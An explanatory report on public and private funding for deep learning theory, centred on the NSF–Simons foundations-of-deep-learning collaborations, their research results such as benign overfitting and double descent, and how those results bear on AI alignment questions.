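# Mainstream funding for deep learning theory and its use in AI alignment research

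## What deep learning theory asks and who pays for it

Researchers in deep learning theory use mathematics, statistics and physics to try to explain how neural networks train, what they learn and when they give right answers on inputs outside their training data. Current chatbots, image generators and speech recognizers all use neural networks. Engineers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error, and the explanations have lagged behind.

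Public science agencies, private science foundations and defense agencies fund deep learning theory to advance knowledge, help industry, train people or serve national security. Another group of funders worries about severe harm from advanced AI and pays for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do. The two groups sometimes want answers to the same questions.

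### Training a network, and three questions about it

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image enters as a list of pixel values; the network multiplies the list by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, repeats this layer after layer, and puts out a label. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of labelled examples, and a computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and starts again. In symbols,

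$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the average loss on the training examples and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. This is gradient descent. In practice engineers mostly estimate each step from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent).

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight and every step in this procedure. But the data, the architecture and the update rule interact in ways that nobody can yet work out in general. Theorists' questions fall roughly into three groups.

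*Why does training find good solutions?* The loss of a deep network is non-convex, which means it can have many separate valleys. A procedure that only moves downhill could get stuck in a bad one, though this rarely happens. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that overparameterized models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples, have so many ways of fitting the data that simple downhill steps are enough to reach one.

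*Why do large networks generalize when they could memorize?* Generalization is a model's performance on inputs it was not trained on. A network with room to store every training example could fit them all without learning the pattern behind them, but it usually learns the pattern anyway.

*What do networks represent inside?* During training, the inner layers come to respond to the directions in the input that matter for the task, which theorists call feature learning. It does not always happen. Simon and colleagues describe two limits for very wide networks, which depend on how the engineer scales the initial weights and the learning rate with width. In one, the features stay fixed, and the network behaves like a kernel method, a classical technique that predicts by weighting training examples by their similarity to the new input. In the other, the features change during training. Under this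 second scaling, the best learning rate hardly changes as the network gets wider, so engineers can tune it on a small model and use it for a large one. "Feature" still has no agreed mathematical definition, and Simon and colleagues list finding one among the field's open problems.

Researchers can study these questions with experiments as well as proofs. The Simons Foundation helped fund a 2026 workshop on this approach at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning* (2026) argues that theorems have so far covered only overly simplified settings, and it calls for controlled experiments that can refute a theory. An experiment of this kind gave the question about memorizing its present form.

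### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so a frog might be labeled "truck". The pictures no longer predicted the labels, so a network could do well on the training set only by memorizing it. They trained standard networks on this data with the same settings they had used with the original labels.

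The networks memorized the labels perfectly or almost perfectly. The figures below come from runs without two common safeguards against memorizing: data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
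|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a bigger Inception network still matched 95.20% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomized, as the networks learned the signal that remained in the data and memorized the random labels.

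So the same network, at the same size and under the same procedure, generalized well in one case and not at all in the other. That was awkward for classical statistical learning theory, which explained good generalization by limits on what a model could fit. The theory's main product is the generalization bound, a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data. One standard version rests on a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

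$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs, $\mathcal H$ is the set of two-way classifiers that some setting of the weights can produce, and each $\sigma_i$ is a fair coin flip worth $+1$ or $-1$. The formula gives a score for how closely, on average, the best-matching classifier in $\mathcal H$ agrees with one random flip per training example. A set of classifiers that cannot fit noise scores near 0, and one that can match any pattern of flips scores 1. Under the bound, the error on new data is at most the training error, plus this score, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

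The random-label experiment comes close to measuring the score directly, and for these networks it is about 1. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but no more useful than a guess. Bounds based on the VC dimension, another measure of how many labelings a class can fit, fail for the same reason. Bounds based on uniform stability fail because they measure how much the trained model changes when one training example is swapped for another, regardless of how the labels relate to the images. They therefore cannot distinguish a network with 86% accuracy from one with 10%.

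Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the set of models that training reaches cannot be much smaller than the set the weights allow. If it were, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels, and their training error would have been high. The usual safeguards against overfitting don't explain the networks' performance either. With both, the small Inception network scored 89.05% on the true labels, only about three points more than without them.

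None of this refutes the classical theorems. They guarantee good generalization for simple classes of models on any source of data whatever, and they leave open that a complicated class may do well on the data that the world happens to supply. How much of a mystery remains is a matter of dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that bounds known for decades already cover the case, for instance this one:

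$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

$R(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ on new data, $\hat R(h)$ its training loss, $\Delta$ the range of the loss and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. $P(h)$ is a weight the analyst gives to $h$ before seeing any data. The bound does not include the size of the model class. If the analyst puts more weight on models that compress into small files, the bound can give a meaningful guarantee even for a network with billions of parameters, provided the network compresses well. Wilson cites such guarantees for large language models.

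The bound is valid, but it largely shifts the puzzle to why gradient descent finds networks that compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues are skeptical of this whole family of explanations. They argue that the length of a single model's description depends on the code chosen to describe it, so simplicity is a less solid notion for one model than for a class of models.

### What an alignment researcher would want from it

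Both the old bounds and the newer ones assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. This limits their use for safety, because alignment researchers mostly worry about a system meeting a situation unlike anything in its training or tests. They hope for a theory that predicts how a model will behave where nobody has tested it.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so may behave differently on new inputs. Most current alignment methods work by choosing the examples or human feedback that a model trains on, which determines what the model does on that data but not how it computes its answers. Developers therefore can't tell from a passed test which of the two networks they have.

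Their worked case comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same behavior. Take a simple solution $S$ that is not what the developer wanted, and a complicated solution $C$ that is. After $n$ examples, the log-odds that Bayesian inference gives to $S$ over $C$ are roughly

$$(\lambda_C-\lambda_S)\log n\;-\;(\ell_S-\ell_C)\,n,$$

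where $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity and $\ell$ its loss. $C$ fits better, so the second term counts against $S$ and wins in the end. But $\log n$ can outweigh $n$ for a while if the difference in loss is small, and during that stretch the unwanted solution is the favorite even though the data point to the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the theorem describes Bayesian inference and that gradient descent need not behave the same way. For now the example shows how a theory could warn of a problem. It does not show that the problem occurs in a deployed system.

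Simon and colleagues give the more institutional reason that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. They also hope to give a firmer foundation to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

### Telling the two kinds of funder apart

Mainstream and safety-motivated funders can want the same theorem, so their stated reasons for paying distinguish them better than the topics of their grants. A funder is mainstream if its stated reason is science, economic benefit, training or defense, and safety-motivated if its stated reason is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The place to look for this reason is the solicitation, the published call that sets out the research questions, funding and rules.

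A joint call by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, is hard to classify. NSF (2020) sought work on the "interpretability, reliability, stability, validation, and fairness of algorithms", topics that many safety researchers would endorse. But the reasons NSF gave were a theoretical footing for the field, better tools for scientific discovery, economic and social benefit, and the training of young scientists. The introduction, program description and review criteria don't mention risks from advanced AI, so the call counts as mainstream. Classifying funders by their reasons also means that a foundation is safety-motivated if it pays for an abstract theorem about kernel methods because it expects the theorem to lower the odds of a catastrophe.

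The rule is limited because it classifies only the money. It doesn't account for what program officers privately think or what the people they fund care about. A mathematician with an NSF grant, for example, may care a good deal about alignment.

### How the money arrives

US law distinguishes grants, cooperative agreements, and contracts by what the government wants from the deal. With a grant, an agency supports a project that the researchers proposed and mostly leaves them to run it. The principal investigator (PI), who leads the grant and is responsible for it, mainly owes the agency reports. NSF requires an annual report, a final report, and a short summary for the public. The NSF–Simons awards were continuing grants, which NSF pays in installments. A cooperative agreement serves the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work, which suits large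 institutes. With a contract, the agency buys research for its own use, and the contractor must deliver what the contract specifies. Defense agencies use all three, but contracts give them the most control over what the researchers do next.

In a residential program, an institute pays for researchers to spend a few weeks or a semester working in the same building, usually without tying the money to a particular result. Simon and colleagues say the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, at Berkeley, played an important part in developing the statistical approach to deep learning through its collaborations and seminars, though this kind of contribution is very hard to measure.

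### How a result gets credited to a program

The usual evidence that a program paid for a result is the paper's funding acknowledgement, which names the grants that supported the work. Almost all major research funders require their grant holders to include one, according to *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022), a study of open funding data.

Papers often name several funders, because co-authors bring their own grants and a single author may hold a handful. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), which grew out of summer-school lectures by the Stanford statistician Andrea Montanari, acknowledges four awards for Montanari alone, two from the NSF, one from the Simons Foundation and one from the Office of Naval Research. Some of this overlap is deliberate, because each project under the NSF–Simons call received two awards of equal size, one from each foundation. Acknowledgements don't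 divide the credit among funders, so each funder can list the paper in its annual report, and anyone who adds up those reports will count it more than once.

A tally based on acknowledgements can also give a funder too little credit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* has fourteen authors, including three at the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research center, and others at Harvard and Berkeley. The only funding listed in its acknowledgements is from the AI company Imbue, for the retreat where the project began, so the tally would credit the Simons Foundation with nothing for this paper.

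Databases that collect these statements add errors of their own. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) found funding information for 5% of new papers in the Web of Science index in 2005 and for more than half in 2021, so a program's output can appear to rise partly because more funding is being recorded. The study could match only 1.9 million of the 7.4 million different spellings of funders' names to a known organization, though these made up 72% of all mentions. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) cites an earlier check that found the same index had lost some funding information for 12% of the articles examined.

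An acknowledgement of a funding program is decent evidence that the program supported someone who worked on the result, but weak evidence that the result would not exist without the program. A missing acknowledgement proves very little.

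## The NSF–Simons collaborations on the foundations of deep learning

In January 2020 the NSF and the Simons Foundation invited universities and research institutes to compete for two large awards under a program called Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL). That summer they chose one team led from the University of California, Berkeley, and another from Johns Hopkins University.

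### The call

NSF expected to spend $10 million, and the Simons Foundation up to $10 million, on two five-year projects, each receiving up to $2 million a year. Each team had to include mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and theoretical computer scientists, and show that all four groups would contribute substantially.

Most of the review criteria specific to this call were about teamwork. Reviewers applied NSF's two standard tests, the potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. They also asked whether the disciplines would really work together, whether the team had a vision for the field, whether its leaders could manage a project of this size, and how it would measure its own progress. NSF ran the review, while Simons Foundation staff suggested reviewers and observed the panels. The senior researchers on both teams had to attend a meeting in New York every year,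 at the Simons Foundation's expense.

NSF justified the mix of disciplines by citing concerns about the interpretability, reliability, stability, validation and fairness of algorithms. It did not define these terms, and none of them appears in the criteria written for the call. Its examples of mathematical problems were approximation (which functions a network can represent), causal inference, convergence and optimization in high dimensions. Generalization was not among the examples, but the call did not exclude it.

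NSF's call also left out language models, deliberate attacks on networks, and systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The omission of language models is unsurprising, since proposals were due two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. National security appears only in the standard list of social benefits that NSF gives all applicants. Because the call was so loose, applicants largely chose the research questions.

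### What each team received

University announcements differ on the amount of funding. EPFL, a Swiss university with a member on the Berkeley team, reported in *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award* that the two teams would split $10 million. A Berkeley announcement carried by BigDATAwire (2020) reported $10 million for the Berkeley team alone, and Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the Foundations of Deep Learning* reported the same amount for the Johns Hopkins team.

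The larger total is correct. NSF announced that each team would receive $10 million over five years, which matches the call's limit of $2 million a year, so the program came to about $20 million. EPFL may have counted only NSF's half. Grantome, a database of US research grants, lists $2 million in fiscal year 2020 for the Berkeley team's NSF award. That is probably an early installment, because NSF's half of the team's money would be $5 million.

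The NSF–Simons program page lists eleven senior researchers on the Berkeley team and sixteen on the Johns Hopkins team. An even split would give each member of the Berkeley team about $180,000 a year and each member of the Johns Hopkins team about $125,000, including the overhead that universities take for buildings and administration. (The Simons Foundation set overhead on its half at 20 percent, well below what large American universities usually charge federal agencies.) Each share might pay for a postdoc or a couple of students, which helps explain why so many papers in this field acknowledge several funders.

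### Two research plans

Peter Bartlett directed the Berkeley-led team, the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, with Bin Yu as his co-investigator at Berkeley. The others were Emmanuel Abbé at EPFL, Mikhail Belkin at San Diego, Amit Daniely at the Hebrew University, Andrea Montanari at Stanford, Roman Vershynin at Irvine, Nathan Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and Alexander Rakhlin, Elchanan Mossel and Nike Sun at MIT. They built their plan on three hypotheses:

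- Overparameterization makes optimization efficient, because gradient descent has so many perfect fits to find.
- Interpolation with implicit regularization enables generalization. Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly. Regularization normally means adding a penalty that favors simple solutions, and it is implicit when the training procedure favors them without one.
- Depth makes a network's representations richer through compositionality, because each layer can build on what the layer before it has computed.

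The team wanted to study these as general mathematical phenomena, and expected the work to yield results for older methods too, such as kernels and decision forests. It also planned a shared postdoc program, exchange visits and an annual summer school.

René Vidal led the Johns Hopkins team, called THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks). Its members included Emmanuel Candès at Stanford, Gitta Kutyniok in Munich, Ingrid Daubechies at Duke, and Yi Ma and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley. The award abstract on Grantome begins with the practical problem that networks' confidence scores are often wrong and that networks can make large mistakes on rare cases. The team divided its work into four parts.

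| Part | Aim | Some of the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Measure what networks can express, and how interpretable, confident, fair and robust they are | Approximation theory, information theory, robust control |
| Learning | Design training methods with guaranteed convergence and generalization | Dynamical systems, non-convex optimization |
| Design | Build architectures that reflect the structure of the data and the task | Algebra, geometry, topology, graph theory |
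| Transferability | Find representations of data that carry over to new tasks | Multiscale analysis, reinforcement learning |

THEORINET's plan includes analyzing interpretability, fairness and robustness, so it matches NSF's five concerns more closely than the Berkeley abstract, which mentions none of them. But the Berkeley team has a clearer test of success, because its hypotheses could turn out to be false, whereas THEORINET lists desirable properties and tools for studying them.

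NSF hoped the collaborations would lead to better neural networks. Juan Meza, who directed its mathematics division, said that by understanding the limits of networks "we can push them to the next level."

### What the teams produced

The Berkeley team's best-known overview is a 2021 survey by Bartlett and colleagues, which fills more than a hundred pages of the journal *Acta Numerica*. Its conjectures resemble the team's first two hypotheses. Much of the survey concerns benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. NSF links the survey to the Berkeley award and one other award.

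The Simons Foundation's *2021 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* summarizes the talks from the first year, and similar pages for later years show how the work developed. These pages describe results but don't count papers or trainees, or track where postdocs went next. Some of the speakers came from outside the two teams, and a talk at the meeting doesn't prove that MoDL funded the work.

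In 2021 most of the talks were about linear models, interpolation and gradient descent. Bartlett's was about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed very slightly so that a network gives a very different answer. With Sébastien Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, he showed that ReLU networks (a standard type) with a fixed number of layers and random weights compute functions that are very close to linear. A linear function shows why that makes them fragile. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, and let $x$ have $d$ entries of size about 1. The length of $x$ is then about $\sqrt d$, but $f(x)$ is typically only about 1 in size, because $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $x$. Now move the input a distance of 2 against $w$:

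$$f(x-2w)=w\cdot x-2\,\|w\|^2=f(x)-2$$

An output of $+1$ becomes $-1$, which flips the answer. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries, so its length is about 55 on this scale, and the change to the photograph is less than 4% of that length. The theorem covers untrained networks. Bartlett suggested that noise in the training labels might be a second cause of adversarial examples.

By 2024 several speakers were working on methods that engineers use with large models. Yu discussed low-rank adaptation, a way to retrain a large model for a new task with relatively little compute. It keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses $W+BA$. Engineers usually give $A$ and $B$ the same learning rate. According to the Simons Foundation's page for the 2024 meeting, Yu, Nikhil Ghosh and Soufiane Hayou used the theory of very wide networks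 and found that this is inefficient in large models and that $B$ should have a much higher rate.

Jingfeng Wu, also at Berkeley, questioned the advice to keep gradient descent's steps small. He studied logistic regression, a simple classifier, on data that a straight boundary can separate. With a large step size $\eta$, the loss first jumps up and down for a number of steps proportional to $\eta$, then shrinks like $1/(\eta t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken. If training runs for $T$ steps, choosing $\eta$ proportional to $T$ can therefore give a final loss of order $1/T^2$, whereas a fixed small step gives $1/T$. For a thousand steps, ignoring constants, the loss would be a millionth with the large step and a thousandth with the small one. Wu's proof is for logistic regression, but he argued that large steps also have provable benefits in some neural networks.

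### Results on unfamiliar data and weak supervision

A few results are relevant to questions that alignment researchers ask. In a talk summarized on the Simons Foundation's page for the 2023 meeting, Abbé discussed networks that learn logical functions when part of the input space never appears in training. Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and the correct answer is $x_1x_2$, but $x_1$ is always $+1$ in the training data. The rules "$x_1x_2$" and "$x_2$" then fit equally well. Abbé showed that certain architectures, including transformers (the design behind current language models), tend to learn the lowest-degree rule that fits the data, which here is "$x_2$". That rule gives the wrong answer whenever $x_1$ is $-1$.

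This is a clear example of the concern, raised by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, that two networks can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. Abbé's result also predicts which of the two solutions training will favor. But the result applies to logical functions, and nobody has an equally clear definition of degree for a chatbot's behavior.

In 2021, Candès took a different approach, offering guarantees for a model's predictions without explaining the model. Conformal prediction turns each prediction into a range that contains the true answer a chosen share of the time, say 90%. The standard guarantee requires new data to resemble the old. Candès presented an algorithm that keeps adjusting as the data change, and its ranges continued to contain the true answer at the chosen rate through the 2008 financial crisis and the early months of COVID-19. But such an algorithm has to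 receive the true answers soon after making its predictions, and it can meet its target on average while still failing at the worst possible moment. It is therefore more useful for forecasting markets than for ruling out one catastrophic action.

Srebro's 2025 talk addressed a question from alignment research. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers could outperform its teacher. They studied this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. According to the Simons Foundation's page for the 2025 meeting, Srebro and his co-authors reproduced the effect in a model simple enough for proofs. Teacher and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer is trained. The teacher has few units and trains on the real task, while the student has many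 units and trains only on the teacher's labels.

The student can still outperform the teacher if training stops early because, roughly speaking, gradient descent learns the main pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's particular mistakes. So the effect doesn't require a sophisticated student or any pretraining. Srebro and his co-authors also proved limits on how much the student can gain from weak supervision. The proof doesn't show how much of the gain in real language models comes from early stopping, since those models already have a great deal of prior knowledge.

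Other talks had little to do with this. In 2023 Guillermo Sapiro of THEORINET presented a study of 160,000 Apple Watch wearers that found a reminder to stand up raised the chance of standing by up to 44%. At the same meeting Belkin argued that a mathematical theory of deep learning is necessary for "a successful AI transition" and may be within reach. This is closer to a safety rationale than anything in NSF's call, but it was a grant holder's view, not the funders'.

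### After five years

The Berkeley team's NSF award was due to end on August 31, 2025, and the two teams gave their fifth-year progress reports in New York that September. By then Vidal had moved from Johns Hopkins to the University of Pennsylvania. NSF required lead researchers to file their closing reports within 120 days after a grant expired, so Berkeley's were due by the end of December unless NSF extended the award.

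At least one part of THEORINET was listed as running a year beyond the original term. Duke University's grant listing, *Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks (THEORINET)*, shows Simons Foundation funding under the mathematician Xiuyuan Cheng until August 2026. The later date may not mean new money, because universities often get extra time to spend what is left of a grant.

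NSF had described MoDL as a one-time call, but it followed up with a related program of its own, SCALE MoDL, whose grant holders joined the annual meetings. The Simons Foundation has since started a collaboration on the physics of learning. That group's 2026 meeting was scheduled to open in New York on September 24, according to the foundation's announcement, *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*.

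## Benign overfitting, a central result of the Berkeley-led group

Statistics textbooks long warned that a model that fits noisy data exactly will predict badly. Noise is the part of a label that cannot be predicted from the input, such as a measurement error or a mislabeled photograph. Several members of the Berkeley-led team had been studying exceptions to this rule before their joint award. Their main results are an experimental finding called double descent and a theorem about benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise exactly with little harm to its predictions.

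### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern and one with too many also fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested models larger than those this curve covers. Test error peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit every training example. As models grew further, it fell again, typically below the lowest point of the U.

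One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The model computed $N$ fixed random functions of each image and trained only the weights that combined them, like a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest norm, or the shortest weight vector. At $N=10{,}000$, one random function per example, the model was useless as a classifier. With larger $N$ it did better than the best small model, and the limit of infinitely many functions, a kernel method, did best. Random forests and ordinary two-layer networks showed the same pattern. For networks trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

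Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to larger models having more ways to fit the data exactly. Near the threshold there are few exact fits, and the model has to bend sharply to hit every point. The many exact fits of a larger model include smoother ones with smaller weights. In a demonstration with ten data points, the norm of the fit (scaled for the number of functions) fell from about 695 with 40 random functions to about 159 with 4,000.

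The peak is easy to miss because it is narrow and because engineers often flatten it by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. Other researchers had seen it before. Belkin and colleagues credit four earlier papers on neural networks, the oldest from 1997, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites physics papers from 1989 and 1990.

### The theorem

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear regression model that has fitted the noise can predict almost as well as the best possible one, as measured by squared error. Double descent doesn't tell us when this is possible.

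Suppose there are $n$ training examples with labels $y_i = x_i\cdot\theta^*+\varepsilon_i$, where $\theta^*$ is the true set of weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If there are more weights than examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit every noisy label exactly. The theorem is about the smallest one:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\{\|\theta\| : x_i\cdot\theta=y_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

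This is a natural choice because gradient descent arrives at it when training starts from zero weights.

How well $\hat\theta$ predicts depends on how the inputs vary. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ give the variance of the inputs along each one. Call a direction strong if its eigenvalue is large and weak if it is small. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions are left, in effect, after setting aside the $k$ strongest:

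$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Both numbers equal the count of remaining directions when the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, and are smaller when a few of them dominate.

Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. In other words, $k^*$ is how many strong directions must be set aside before the rest form a crowd of weak ones that is large compared with the sample. The noise then adds to the prediction error, up to constant factors,

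$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

This is the variance term. Its first part, $k^*/n$, is the ordinary error from estimating $k^*$ numbers from $n$ examples, which a statistician who ignored the weak directions would also have. The second part, $n/R_{k^*}$, is the additional error from fitting the noise exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so the noise is harmless only if $k^*$ is much smaller than $n$ and $R_{k^*}$ is much larger.

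### An example with 100 data points

Take $n=100$ and five strong directions, each with variance 1. Add a number of equally weak directions whose variances sum to 10.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | $k^*/n$ | $n/R_{k^*}$ | Variance term, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
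| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

These figures leave out the theorem's constants, so they show only how the error scales. The figure in the row with 200 weak directions also holds only if $b$ is at most 2. If $b$ is larger, no $k$ qualifies, and the theorem guarantees an error of at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. Overfitting is harmful in that row for any $b$.

More weak directions help because they let the model fit the noise in one example with less effect on its other predictions. Let $u_i$ be the part of input $i$ that lies in the weak directions, and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise in that example. The model can fit this noise by adding a small multiple of $u_i$, $\varepsilon_i u_i/\|u_i\|^2$, to its weights. This changes the prediction on example $i$ by exactly $\varepsilon_i$. It hardly affects any other prediction, because two random vectors in 100,000 dimensions are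 almost perpendicular.

For a new input with fingerprint $u$, the change is $\varepsilon_i\,(u\cdot u_i)/\|u_i\|^2$. With $p$ equally weak directions, this is typically about $\varepsilon_i/\sqrt p$. The contributions of the $n$ examples have random signs and partly cancel, so their combined variance is about $n\sigma^2/p$. This is the $n/R_{k^*}$ part of the formula, which is 0.001 for $p=100{,}000$ and 0.5 for $p=200$.

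The strong directions pick up little of the noise for a related reason. Bartlett and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that the weak directions act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty, a standard statistical way to discourage large weights. Its size is the sum of the weak eigenvalues, here 10. They call this self-induced regularization because it comes from the data and nobody has to add it.

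The penalty also increases the bias term, the error that would remain even with noiseless labels, because the model shrinks the true weights and cannot learn directions that its 100 examples barely cover. In the original theorem, the bound on this error is proportional to $\sqrt{r_0/n}$ when $r_0$ is below $n$. In the example $r_0=15$, so the bound is about 39% of the signal's variance. A sharper bound by Tsigler and Bartlett, which the survey reports, replaces this with the square of the ratio of the penalty to $n$, plus the signal in the weak directions. If the true weights lie entirely in the strong directions, this bound falls to $(10/100)^2$, or 1% of the signal's variance.

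Benign overfitting therefore needs a great many weak directions of similar size, but their total variance must stay small compared with $n$. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, few rates of eigenvalue decay meet both conditions. For eigenvalues of the form $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in a finite-dimensional space with far more dimensions than examples, where a little random variation in every direction is enough.

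### Who paid for the first results

These results came before the NSF–Simons award. Belkin and colleagues posted their paper in December 2018, and the theorem followed in June 2019, a year before NSF and the Simons Foundation chose the teams. The theorem's journal version came out in late 2020, so dating it by journal publication would wrongly place it after the award.

The acknowledgements list smaller funding sources. Bartlett, Long and colleagues thank NSF for an earlier grant, Google for a research award, and Spanish funders for supporting Gábor Lugosi, one of the four authors. Belkin and colleagues name two NSF grants and a Sloan fellowship. The same two NSF grants supported *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which calculated the error of some linear models at about the same time. Montanari was also working on the problem independently with colleagues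 at Stanford and elsewhere.

NSF helped pay for the central result, but through ordinary grants. The team's hypothesis that a model can fit its data exactly and still generalize well grew out of its members' earlier work. The two teams met in the fall of 2021 to report on their first year, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2021). The theorem had appeared more than two years earlier.

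### From linear regression to kernels and simple networks

The team's members then connected and extended these results. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) surveyed the field in terms of interpolation and overparameterization, and argued that interpolation helps separate questions about generalization from those about optimization.

The more mathematical survey by Bartlett and colleagues describes a simple way to make overfitting harmless, which is to add a very narrow spike to any good, smooth prediction rule at each training point, just tall enough to reach the noisy label. The rule then fits every training point, but new inputs almost never land on a spike. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that trained deep networks also split into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise.

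The survey shows such a split for kernel methods and for two simplified kinds of two-layer network. In a random features model, the first layer stays at its random starting values. In a neural tangent model, all the weights can change, but so little that the network's output is a linear function of the changes. With the same number of parameters, the two models generalize about equally well. Much of this draws on earlier papers, though the survey adds new theorems, including one on what neural tangent models can represent when data are unlimited. For classification, it cites a 2019 formula for the test error of classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

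Some of the survey's results set limits on benign overfitting. For certain kernels, it cannot occur if the number of input dimensions stays fixed. In the random features model, fitting the data exactly gives the lowest test error only when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value. Below that value, an explicit penalty on large weights does better.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, September 2026) extended the theory to other ways of choosing among exact fits. Neither Barzilai nor Shamir is among the senior researchers on the NSF–Simons teams. They pursued the extension because engineers now often train with methods such as Adam. In some settings, Adam favors the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), while plain gradient descent favors the one with the smallest ordinary length (the $\ell_2$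 norm). They proved that overfitting can be benign for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$, without the usual assumption that the inputs follow a bell curve.

The requirements differ a good deal, however. Write $m$ for the number of weak directions and $s^2$ for the variance along each. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the condition is

$$s^2m\ll n\ll m,$$

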